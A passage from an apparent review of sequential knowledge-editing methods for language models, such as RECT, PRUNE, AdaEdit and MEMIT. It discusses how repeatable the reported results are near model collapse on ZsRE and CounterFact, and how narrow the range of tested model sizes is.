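All these long comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method or theory, who had more reason to tune their own editor than to find the best settings for RECT, PRUNE or AdaEdit. Still, several groups promoting different methods found that the three constraints do not keep a model working through long runs of single edits. Some of the researchers behind RECT and PRUNE reached a similar view in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, writing that RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit "only marginally extend the scope of editing".

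Results near the point of collapse are not very repeatable. After 10,000 ZsRE edits made one at a time to GPT-J, MEMIT with a history term had an efficacy of zero in the BetaEdit paper but 38.9 in the GEdit paper. On CounterFact, the two papers' figures are close, at 27.2 and 26.7. The gains of a few points that RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit show on GPT-J when edits are made one at a time therefore deserve less weight than their consistent loss of generality when the base editor is working.

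The tests also cover a narrow range of models. Most use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest is the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 used to test MOSE. Size alone doesn't reliably predict how a larger model would behave. With HSE and single edits, GPT-J keeps more of its CounterFact edits than the slightly larger LLaMA-3, but fewer of its ZsRE edits.
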